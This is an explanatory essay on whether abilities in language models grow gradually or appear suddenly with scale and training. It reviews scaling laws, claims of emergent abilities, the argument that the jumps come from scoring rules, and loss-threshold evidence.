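# Does understanding in neural networks grow gradually or in sudden jumps?

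## What would it mean for understanding to grow gradually or to jump?

Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them on examples instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule, and the networks get better as they grow larger or train for longer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, reports that average error over a great deal of text falls steadily, while performance on many individual tasks changes sharply, both from one model size to the next and during training. For example, a model and a somewhat larger one can both fail at a task that the next larger model can do.

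People who use the models report something similar. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote on his weblog that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, two models of late 2025, felt like an inflection point, where incremental improvement "tips across an invisible capability line" and many harder coding problems become solvable. In this description, the models improve gradually, but the range of problems they can solve grows suddenly. Whether their understanding jumped depends on which of these changes one is asking about and how one measures it.

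### Networks, tokens and training

A neural network takes in numbers, multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the results and passes them on through many layers. The numbers that training adjusts are called parameters. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained networks with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. Kimi K3, the largest leading model with downloadable parameters in mid-2026, has 2.8 trillion.

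A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list (50,257 of them in the 2020 experiments). In pretraining, the main stage of training, it is trained to predict the next token of a text from the tokens before it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017 whose distinctive part is the attention head. For each position in the text, a head gives every earlier token a weight and passes on a mixture of their information in proportion to those weights. Some heads come to specialise, for instance in grammatical relations or rare tokens. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out a computation researchers can identify.

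Training reduces a number called the loss. For a language model, the loss is the average surprise, where surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the surprise is 0 for a probability of 100%, 0.69 for 50%, 2.30 for 10% and 4.61 for 1%.

Each step of training runs a batch of text through the network, computes the loss and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Kaplan's team typically used 250,000 steps, with about half a million tokens in each. Developers save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and can examine them afterwards. The parameters start with random values, and the order of the training text is also random. A single number, the random seed, determines both, so two runs that differ only in their seeds have different starting values and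 see the text in a different order. To find out what a network can do, researchers usually give it a benchmark, a standard set of questions with a scoring rule.

### The smooth law for the average

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls with size along a power law. For models with plenty of data and long enough training,

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that merely encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. Doubling N multiplies the loss by about 0.95, whatever the starting size. The constant 8.8 × 10¹³ has no deeper meaning, since it depends on how one cuts text into tokens. These are the values the formula gives for four sizes, with the loss converted back into a typical (geometric mean) probability for the right token:

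| Parameters | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.02 | 1.8% |
| 10 million | 3.37 | 3.4% |
| 100 million | 2.83 | 5.9% |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 9.3% |

The same team fitted a similar law to the training of a single model. After an initial transient, the loss that further training could remove shrinks as a power of the number of steps (counted as if each step used a very large batch). With their fitted constants, this removable loss is about 1 after 2,100 steps, 0.17 after 21,000 and 0.03 after 210,000. So the average loss falls smoothly with both model size and training time.

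*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) revised the details, showing that large models need far more text than the 2020 paper had recommended. Its model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed the larger Gopher. The revised law, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives it, is L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where D is the number of training tokens and E is a floor that no amount of scale removes. Some floor must exist because text is partly unpredictable.

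The law is an empirical fit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on larger runs than those used to fit it, and its predictions got worse as the gap in computation widened. There is also no agreed explanation for the law. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls the reason for the power law unclear, and Zhao (2026), in the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, cautions that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without fully explaining what causes it.

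None of this rules out sudden gains in particular abilities, because the loss is an average over a huge number of predictions. Suppose a skill matters for one token in ten thousand, and the probability a network gives the right answer on those tokens rises from 1% to 99%. The loss on those tokens drops by 4.6, but the average loss drops by less than 0.0005, which is too little to see on a graph.

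### Where a jump could happen, and what could jump

Understanding could grow gradually or jump along two axes: scale and training time. Studies of scale compare separate networks, each trained from scratch, that differ in model size or, more broadly, in data and computation. An ability is called emergent if the smaller networks lack it, the larger ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Studies of training follow one network from checkpoint to checkpoint. Grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early and succeeds on unseen ones only much later, happens along this second axis. Evidence about one axis cannot replace evidence about the other, because a skill might arrive abruptly in every training run and still improve evenly with size, if the larger networks acquire it a little earlier or a little more completely.

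Calendar time is a third axis, easily confused with the other two. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the loss of 13 OpenAI models against their release dates. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This sharp change in slope is in the average loss itself. But successive releases can differ in size, data and training method at once, so the change does not show that loss stopped varying smoothly with size, or that any one network changed suddenly while it trained.

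On either axis, it also matters what is supposed to have jumped. It may be a score, such as the share of benchmark questions a model gets right, or a mechanism inside the network, such as a circuit that performs addition. It may also be understanding, which nobody observes directly and which people infer from scores and mechanisms. Barez and colleagues stress that changes in behaviour and changes in mechanism need not coincide or be equally abrupt. A score can jump even though the circuit behind it developed gradually, if older mechanisms determined the output in the meantime. Conversely, if a task draws on a dozen circuits that each form quickly but at different times, the score could rise gradually. A sudden rise in a score is therefore weak evidence about what happened inside the network, and even weaker evidence about understanding.

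### What counts as abrupt

Strictly speaking, training contains no jumps. Each step changes the parameters by a small amount, and the network's output probabilities vary continuously with its parameters. When researchers call a change abrupt, they mean that most of it happens within a small part of the range they are looking at. For example, if a network's accuracy on a task rises from 10% to 90% within 2,500 steps of a 250,000-step run, the change takes up 1% of the run. Most people would call that a jump, even though it is gradual when viewed one step at a time.

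A further difficulty with model size is that there are gaps between the sizes tested. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* points out that training a large model costs so much that developers can typically do it only once, and neighbouring sizes in a published comparison may differ several-fold. If the smaller of two neighbours fails and the larger succeeds, only training models of intermediate sizes would show whether performance jumps or rises steadily between them. Checkpoints have the same problem to a lesser degree, because it is easy to save more of them.

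The choice of axis matters as much. Graphs of scaling normally use a logarithmic axis, on which each tenfold increase takes up the same width. In the table, the loss falls by 1.64 between 1 million and 1 billion parameters, and 0.65 of that comes between 1 million and 10 million. On an ordinary axis, this first stretch fills less than 1% of the width, so the curve drops steeply and then runs almost flat. On a logarithmic axis, the three tenfold increases, with drops of 0.65, 0.54 and 0.45, have equal widths, so the curve slopes gently.

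The choice of axis can also make steady growth look sudden, which matters most for claims about sudden abilities. If a score rises in exact proportion to model size and reaches 100% at 1 billion parameters, it forms a straight line on an ordinary axis. On a logarithmic axis, the same score is 0.1% at 1 million parameters, 1% at 10 million, 10% at 100 million and 100% at 1 billion, so it stays low for two thirds of the graph and then surges. Both graphs are accurate, but a developer who makes each new model ten times larger than the last will see the surge, with little warning from the earlier models.

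The units of the vertical axis are also a problem. A forum post titled *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* gives the example of a maths test on which someone's chance of outscoring you rises from 50% to 73% to 88%. These are equal steps in the logarithm of the odds, a standard statistical scale, but that doesn't mean the person gained the same amount of mathematical ability each time. The post makes the same point about loss, which it compares to human reaction time, a measure that is related to intelligence but not linearly.

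OpenAI's figures show how much this matters. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argues that developers should compare their models by loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a short summary of his article, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data, and a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 47%. That rise sounds modest for a change that led to new mathematics, and we can't tell from loss alone whether the advance was small or large. Better prediction is probably not the only cause of the results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), by then at Anthropic, notes that pretraining loss doesn't account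 for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

### A working sense of understanding

In these debates, understanding something usually means having a general rule, or an internal model of the subject, that also handles new cases, rather than a store of answers. For example, there are 10,000 sums that add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Suppose a network trains on 7,000 of them and ends up getting every one right. It may have stored 7,000 answers, or it may have found a procedure equivalent to adding the units and carrying the tens. Testing it on the other 3,000 sums would show which, because stored answers don't help with those and the procedure solves them all. Researchers call success on unseen examples generalisation, which Zhao describes as performing well beyond the training sample.

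This definition is testable, though the test is cleaner for sums than for language, because a large language model's training text is so vast that it is hard to be sure a question is new. There are also in-between cases. A network may add two-digit numbers correctly but fail on three digits, or it may have the procedure but still rely on memory for the most common sums. Understanding in this sense could grow in two ways, with the rule covering more cases or the network relying on it more often, and either change could be gradual or sudden.

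People disagree about whether learning a general rule is enough for understanding. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) devotes a section to the sceptical case about language models, followed by the replies. A sceptic can accept that the network in the example has learned to add and will get the remaining 3,000 sums right, but still deny that it understands what a number is.

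## Which abilities were reported to appear suddenly in larger models?

The first well-known report of a sudden ability also concerned addition. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model, describes a test with 2,000 random problems in each of ten kinds of arithmetic. The researchers did not train the models for this test. They placed solved problems before each question, a method known as few-shot prompting, and accepted only answers that were exactly right.

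Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) report in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that accuracy on three-digit addition was below 1% for models with fewer than 6 billion parameters, 8% for the model with 13 billion, and 80% for the model with 175 billion.

The largest model probably hadn't just memorized the answers. OpenAI's researchers searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit addition problems, each written two ways, and found only 17 of them. Many wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests the model was calculating more than recalling. But accuracy fell to about 25% on four-digit problems and 10% on five-digit ones.

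In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), researchers asked GPT-3 models of different sizes to name the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest model gave the right names almost no probability. Larger models favoured George Washington for both questions, and still larger models got both right. The paper calls these "phases of learning", but it also reports that the loss on the correct answer improved smoothly with size.

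### The definition and its debt to physics

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases of abilities that only larger models have and named them emergent abilities. On a graph, performance stays near random up to some scale and then climbs well above random. Near random means about 25% on an exam with four options per question and about 0% on three-digit sums. The paper sets no numerical cut-off for "near" or "well above".

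This definition is based on a more general one, that emergence is when quantitative changes in a system produce qualitative changes in its behaviour. Wei's team trace the general definition to the physicist Philip Anderson's essay *More Is Different* (1972), which argued that knowing the fundamental laws of nature isn't enough to work out how large collections of particles will behave. His main example was superconductivity, in which a material conducts electricity without resistance. Physicists had all the laws they needed to explain it 30 years before they succeeded.

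Wei's team borrowed the idea loosely from Anderson. He asked whether a scientist could derive a whole from its parts, whereas they ask whether the performance curve of small networks continues as expected in large ones. An ability could therefore meet their definition even if someone later explained it completely in terms of circuits. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across the sciences, credits their paper with making talk of a "phase transition" in language models concrete and rigorous, and counts more than 5,500 citations of it in four years. The definition seems less than rigorous, because it leaves its main terms to the reader's judgement.

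### Other cases

Wei's team measure training computation in floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. Training the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 took 2.3 × 10²² operations and the 175-billion-parameter version took 3.1 × 10²³, so the rise from 8% to 80% came with about 14 times as much computation.

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects including history, mathematics and law, followed a similar pattern. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Gopher, trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations, scored about 25%, no better than guessing. The full 280-billion-parameter version, trained with 5.5 × 10²³ operations, scored 60%. The gains were largest in the humanities and social sciences and smallest in science and mathematics.

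The evidence for a sudden jump is less clear for word unscrambling. Google's LaMDA models got almost every scrambled word wrong up to about 27 billion parameters, then improved sharply. But the GPT-3 paper reported that performance on five similar puzzles generally grew smoothly with size. The two reports used different models, puzzles and numbers of solved examples (two for LaMDA, 100 for GPT-3). The number of examples can greatly affect performance. When the largest GPT-3 model had to restore words whose letters had been rotated, it succeeded about 4% of the time with no example, 22% with one and 38% with 100. A model may therefore seem to lack an ability that it would show with a different prompt.

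Wei's team also apply the term to techniques that help only large models. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user shows the model examples with the intermediate steps written out, so that it writes out its own steps before answering. On mathematical word problems, this beat ordinary prompting only for LaMDA models with about 69 billion parameters (1.3 × 10²³ operations) or more. In a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei adds that the technique makes small models perform worse, and suggests that they lose track of long chains of reasoning. Some techniques work at a much smaller scale, however. Training models to write out intermediate results on a "scratchpad" improved eight-digit addition in models with as few as 40 million parameters.

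### Measuring breakthroughs across many tasks

A handful of striking graphs can't show how common such rises are. BIG-bench, which Srivastava and colleagues released in 2022, offered a broader sample, with more than 200 tasks that many different researchers had contributed. It also came with two formulas for the shape of a scaling curve, which Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, later reused. Let y₁, y₂ and so on be the scores of a family of models, from smallest to largest. Then

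breakthroughness = I / √(median of (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²)

linearity = I / √(mean of (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²)

where I is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, with a minus sign if the smaller model has the higher one. The formulas differ only in using the median or the mean. One huge step hardly affects the median but greatly increases the mean, so it gives a high breakthroughness and a low linearity.

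Suppose eight models score 10%, 20% and so on up to 80%. Each step is 10 points and the total rise is 70, so breakthroughness and linearity are both 7. If the scores are instead 1%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% and 71%, the total rise is still 70 points, but breakthroughness is 70 and linearity is only 2.9.

These formulas don't account for how far apart the model sizes are, so their results can be misleading. Consecutive GPT-3 models mostly differ in size by a factor of two or three, but the last step, from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters, is a factor of 13. If scores on these eight models rose in a straight line against the logarithm of model size, the formulas would give a breakthroughness of 9.3 and a linearity of 5.9. Breakthroughness also becomes unstable when the small models all score nearly the same, because its formula divides by a number close to zero.

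*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) compares 6 BIG-bench tasks that show breakthroughs with 12 that improve linearly. It plots accuracy against perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rather than model size. As perplexity fell, accuracy rose gradually on the linear tasks, but on the breakthrough tasks it rose steeply once perplexity dropped below 8. A perplexity of 8 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of 12.5%. Across 74 tasks, accuracy followed perplexity in much the same way whatever the model's size, so the abilities seem to depend more on how well a model predicts text than on how many parameters it has.

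Wei's team sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They classed 58 as improving smoothly, 67 as emergent, 45 as flat because no model beat chance, and 40 as fitting none of these groups. Of the emergent tasks, 42 rose above chance only with PaLM, Google's largest model family at the time. The kinds of task with the highest share of emergent cases included analogical reasoning, emotional understanding and telling apart the senses of a word. Arithmetic, a well-known example of emergence, had a fairly low share, and the team found no clear trend overall. Even closely related tasks behaved differently. "Simple arithmetic" improved smoothly, "modified arithmetic" was emergent, and "multistep arithmetic" stayed flat.

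### Why this worried people concerned with safety

Ganguli and his co-authors at the AI company Anthropic noted that a model's loss is predictable, but its performance on a single task, which barely affects the loss, may not be. They compared this with the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. Besides addition and the MMLU exam, they cited a family of Google models that write computer programs. After very small gains over a hundredfold increase in size, the share of programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the models grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters.

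This combination gives developers a reason to build models that they can't fully assess. A company can use the scaling law to estimate roughly how much improvement its money will buy, which makes a large investment less risky. But it can't use the law to predict which new abilities will come with the improvement, and some of them could be dangerous. Testing a smaller model first may not help, because a dangerous ability may appear only in the larger one. Even in the finished model, an ability can go unnoticed until someone happens to try the right input.

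Ganguli and colleagues asked Anthropic's own language models to predict whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend, though they believe nobody should give such models this task. Accuracy increased with size and reached 63% at 52 billion parameters, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a commercial risk score. When the prompt mentioned race, the largest model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.2 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.9 times for COMPAS. Yet this bias grew smoothly beyond about 12 billion parameters, and in a separate test the toxicity of the models' text also rose smoothly. The surprise was that the models could do the task at all, and with such a bias, so a harmful ability can surprise developers even when it grows gradually.

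### Sharpness and unpredictability

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, dispute the claim that abilities appear suddenly in larger models, but they state it more clearly than its defenders had. They divide it into sharpness, meaning that an ability goes from absent to present almost at once, and unpredictability, meaning that nobody can foresee the scale at which this happens. One can occur without the other. Water freezes sharply but at a known temperature, while the bias in Anthropic's models grew smoothly and still came as a surprise.

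The definition Wei's team gave doesn't strictly require a sudden jump. An ability that is missing at 7 billion parameters and present at 280 billion satisfies it, even if performance would have risen steadily at the sizes in between. Later writers have made the claim stronger. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the research, states that emergent abilities do not result from gradual improvement, although it also asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if performance improves continuously on a finer measure.

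Schaeffer and his co-authors argue that most of the reported jumps come from scoring rules that give no credit for partly correct answers. If they are right, the underlying improvement is gradual, but a developer who saw only the small models' scores still couldn't tell when larger models would start getting the sums right. Conversely, a good forecasting method would make a jump predictable but no less sharp.

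In his blog post, Wei defends unpredictability more firmly than sharpness. He accepts that performance might look smooth if there were enough model sizes, but argues that a later rise can't be predicted from a flat line. According to him, GPT-4's loss on some tests can be predicted from models with less than a thousandth of its computation, while other behaviour can't be predicted even from models with half the computation. This argument only covers forecasts made by extending the same score. In their paper, Wei and colleagues write that emergent abilities are absent from small models and "thus" can't be predicted by simple extrapolation, which leaves open whether another measurement could predict them.

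Results on Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, support Wei's point about the limits of expert judgement. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example, and its creators suggested that its design or training might be to blame. Google then built PaLM without the changes they had proposed, and it beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

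### How few models there were

Much of the evidence rests on very few networks, as the model sizes that Wei's team list make clear:

| Family | Number of sizes | Two largest sizes (parameters) | Increase in training computation between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 13 | 69 billion, 137 billion | 5 times |
| GPT-3 | 8 | 13 billion, 175 billion | 14 times |
| Gopher | 4 | 7.1 billion, 280 billion | 43 times |
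| Chinchilla | 4 | 7.1 billion, 70 billion | 66 times |
| PaLM | 3 | 62 billion, 540 billion | 9 times |

Gopher's rise on the exam took place entirely between its two largest models, so the data fit either a leap at 100 billion parameters or a steady climb from 8 billion. LaMDA provides better evidence of a sudden rise because it has more sizes. Its score on modified arithmetic still stayed near zero over several orders of magnitude of computation before rising at about 69 billion parameters. However, as Zhao and colleagues point out, such curves usually rest on a single training run at each size, so luck may also have affected where the rises appeared.

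The thresholds also moved after the first reports. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, PaLM scored above chance with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, though both were larger and trained with more computation. Wei's team suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this. Models have since become capable at much smaller sizes. Zhao's team reset part of a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and retrained it briefly. It then scored at or above chance on MMLU, but below its original level, so the original model must have scored above chance. It was about a fifth of the size at which Gopher and Chinchilla still scored no better than chance.

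The most capable models can now do much harder things than these tests required. Two of the 45 tasks that every model failed in 2022 involved writing programs, and Willison saw models cross a "capability line" in that field in late 2025. GPT-3 had trouble carrying a 1 in arithmetic, while the OpenAI model in Pachocki's 2026 figures was producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

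## Are the jumps created by the way answers are scored?

The largest GPT-3 model can add three-digit numbers, but the small ones almost always fail. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this jump to how researchers scored the answers. Their paper won an Outstanding Paper award in 2023 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

The argument starts from the scaling law. Suppose the loss on each token of an answer follows the same kind of power law as the average loss, (N/c)^α, with a constant c and a negative α. The exact form doesn't matter, as long as the decline is smooth. The probability of the right token is then

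p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

which rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Now mark the answers by exact match, which gives credit only if every token is right. If an answer has L tokens, and a mistake on one token makes a mistake on the next no more or less likely, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For an answer of ten tokens, the two scores look like this:

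| Chance that each token is right (p) | Chance that all ten are right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 0.1 |

Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model has the same independent chance, p, of getting each one right. Raising p from 50% to 80% adds less than 11 points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 80% to 99% adds about 80. A plot of exact matches is therefore nearly flat before it surges, even though the number of wrong tokens in the same answers falls steadily. The effect grows with the length of the answer and disappears if the answer is a single token.

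The paper acknowledges that mistakes on different tokens are not really independent, which can make a big difference to the score. Suppose answers are ten tokens long, and a model gets each token right 99% of the time on half the questions and 50% of the time on the other half. Its average p is 74.5%, so the formula predicts an exact-match score of 5%, but the model would actually score 45%. When mistakes cluster in certain questions, real scores are higher than p^L, so the formula is a guide to the shape of the curve but can't be used to calculate a particular model's score.

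### Small scores that look like zero

The model in the first row of the table answers about one question in a thousand correctly. That is far better than guessing, since a random string of ten digits would be right once in ten billion attempts. But on a test of 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1%, and this model would get every question wrong about 90% of the time (0.999^100 = 0.905). It would then score 0%, the same as a model that had learned nothing.

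A longer test makes a score of zero less likely. With 2,000 questions, the number OpenAI used for each kind of arithmetic, the model would get two right on average, but it would still have a 14% chance of getting none. With 10,000 questions it would get about ten right, and a score of zero would be very unlikely. Schaeffer and colleagues say that short tests have poor resolution, and they list this as a cause of apparent emergence, along with the choice of score and the small number of large models tested.

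### Three tests of the explanation

The researchers first tested the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI let outsiders query, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They gave each model two solved examples per prompt and asked it to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or changed to reach the right answer. Under this measure, the improvement was gradual. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance under exact match, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^L predicts.

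This is good evidence that exact match exaggerated the jump in arithmetic, but it comes from only four model sizes, and the largest model is 26 times the size of the next. A smooth-looking line can't show what happens between those two sizes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* also objects to the logarithmic vertical axis used to plot the results of the longer test, on which a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same space as a rise from 1% to 10%.

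GPT-3 improved quickly at addition even when we allow for the scoring. Its accuracy on three-digit sums rose from 8% to 80% between its two largest sizes. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, accuracy per digit would have risen from 43% to 93%, and the average loss per digit would have fallen from 0.84 to 0.07, a factor of eleven. For the same increase in size, the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues predicts that the loss on ordinary text falls by only 18%. So the model improved much faster at addition than at text in general, and the scoring rule doesn't explain why.

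The second test used BIG-bench. Other companies' models were mostly closed to outsiders, so the researchers worked from published results. They reasoned that an ability that really appears suddenly should do so under any sensible score. Yet in a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, the abilities appeared under only 4 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred scores. Two of those scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the abilities. Multiple-choice grade gives 1 if the model puts the highest probability on the right option and 0 otherwise. The LaMDA models had jumped on some tasks under this score, but the jumps disappeared when the researchers rescored those tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth.

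The 92% would be less impressive if most BIG-bench tasks used those two scores to begin with. The authors reply that BIG-bench often applies several scores to the same task, so other scores had a chance to show a jump. They also searched for jumps with the breakthroughness formula and found them under at most 5 of the 39 scores, but *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* points out that the search counted only values above 100. That threshold is so high that even the imaginary models in the last section whose score leapt from 7% to 71% would not reach it. The result from Wei's list doesn't have this problem, because Wei chose the cases by eye.

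The authors add a warning about chance. With some 220 tasks, 40 scores and 10 model families, there are a great many curves to look through, and a few will look like jumps by luck. (They put the number of combinations at about a million, though their own figures multiply to 88,000.)

For the third test, the researchers tried to create jumps in networks that process images, where they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks of different sizes to recognise handwritten digits, and accuracy rose smoothly with size. When they gave credit only if a network classified every digit in a set correctly, a sudden "ability" appeared. They got the same result with transformers that recognise handwritten characters. They also trained networks to compress and rebuild photographs. The average error fell smoothly with size, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen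 cut-off rose sharply. These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump without any sudden change in how well the networks do the underlying task, but they can't show that this happened in any particular language model.

### Exact answers are often what people need

Wei accepts that some jumps become smooth under another score, but doesn't think this makes them unimportant. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but he thinks giving it partial credit does little to test whether the model can add, and that any rule for how much credit to give would be arbitrary. Koyejo, by contrast, proposes asking how well a model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third, in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). In the article's example, 376 seems a much better answer to 100 + 278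 than −9.34.

The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the models to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The post accepts this account of the graphs and still denies that all emergent abilities are a mirage, because many real tasks are hurdles. A long piece of reasoning can fail at any step. If it has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, the whole thing succeeds 11% of the time, and at 99% per step it succeeds 90% of the time. The numbers are those in the table, but here the task itself demands that everything be right, and nobody chose a harsh way to mark it. (A model that notices and corrects its own mistakes will do better than this.)

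The same disagreement came up in a LessWrong forum discussion of Schaeffer and colleagues' paper. One commenter objected that researchers had picked accuracy before they knew the results, whereas the smooth scores were chosen afterwards to explain the jumps away. Another replied that partial credit is an obvious idea, and predicted that edit distance and the Brier score would keep giving smooth curves on most benchmarks, which would be a fair test. A third gave an example where only complete success matters, saying that a model that can design 90% of a pathogen may be harmless, while one that can design all of it is extremely dangerous.

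Wei is right that a sudden rise in correct answers matters to the people who use a model or who may be harmed by it, but that doesn't explain what causes the rise. If p rises steadily and the task requires ten correct steps, the model becomes useful quite suddenly even though nothing inside it changed quickly. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues on the question of whether understanding itself jumps.

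### When the smooth score measures something else

A smooth score is evidence of smooth learning only if it measures the ability in question. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. The answer 2724 has a small edit distance because only one digit is wrong, but it is off by 7,000. Edit distance also misses the numerical closeness in Quanta's example, because it scores 376 and 978 as equally far from 378.

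Closeness in value may not be the right standard for arithmetic. A model that writes 2724 has got three digits right, including some that depend on carrying, so it has probably learned a good part of the procedure. But a model could also earn partial credit on every question without being able to add, because the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and there are just 100 such pairs to memorise. A steadily rising score could therefore mean that the model is slowly getting better at one procedure, or that it is picking up several separate tricks and only later learns to carry.

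Scores on multiple-choice questions also depend on how a model divides probability among the wrong options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question with four options, where a model gives the right one a probability of 40%. If the other 60% is spread evenly, each wrong option has 20% and the model answers correctly. If it all goes to one wrong option, the model answers incorrectly. The probability of the right answer can therefore improve smoothly, but we can't always tell from it whether the model will choose that answer.

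They checked how much this matters with five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with the amount of training computation for about 90% of the questions. When they measured the right answer's probability relative to the other options, the share fell to 40%. Switching to the Brier score, the continuous score from the 2023 paper, barely changed this. These results describe scatter in individual questions and aren't evidence of sudden jumps. But they do show that the smoothest measure, log-probability, was smooth partly because it left out the wrong answers, which a model has to reject to get the question right.

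### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed experimental reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted performance on 12 sets of questions against pretraining loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

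On eight of the sets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. These four were the MMLU exam, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and two sets of mathematical word problems, one in English and one in Chinese. The team suspects that these four sets are harder. The multiple-choice format doesn't seem to be the reason, because performance on a reading test with a similar format improved from the start.

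To find out whether the scoring had created the threshold, Du's team rescored the two exams with continuous measures. The probability of the right option stayed flat and then rose, as accuracy did. The Brier score began to improve before the threshold, which seems to support the view that scoring creates the jumps, but the team argues that this early improvement isn't real progress on the exam.

Their argument depends on how the Brier score works. For each question, it adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. On a four-option exam where each letter is right equally often, a model that is always certain the answer is A scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, which averages 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model's answers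 depend on the question, yet the second has half the error of the first. Only a score below 0.75 shows knowledge of the subject, and the models didn't get below it until they reached the threshold.

Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA test. They believe the published Brier scores had been divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat random guessing on the four tasks shown, and most of the smooth improvement came from smaller models becoming less confident in wrong answers. This is a strong objection to one of the main pieces of evidence for the view that the jumps are a mirage, but it depends on a guess about how the scores were calculated.

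Du and colleagues write that performance "gradually climbs" once the loss is below 2.2, so the ability need not arrive in a leap. Their formula keeps performance at the level of guessing until the loss reaches that threshold, then lets it rise steadily as the loss falls further. This supports Wei's argument that a later rise can't be predicted from a flat line, but it is weaker evidence that the rise is sharp. The team scored the word problems only by exact match on the final answer, so p^L could still explain why those scores stayed so low for so long.

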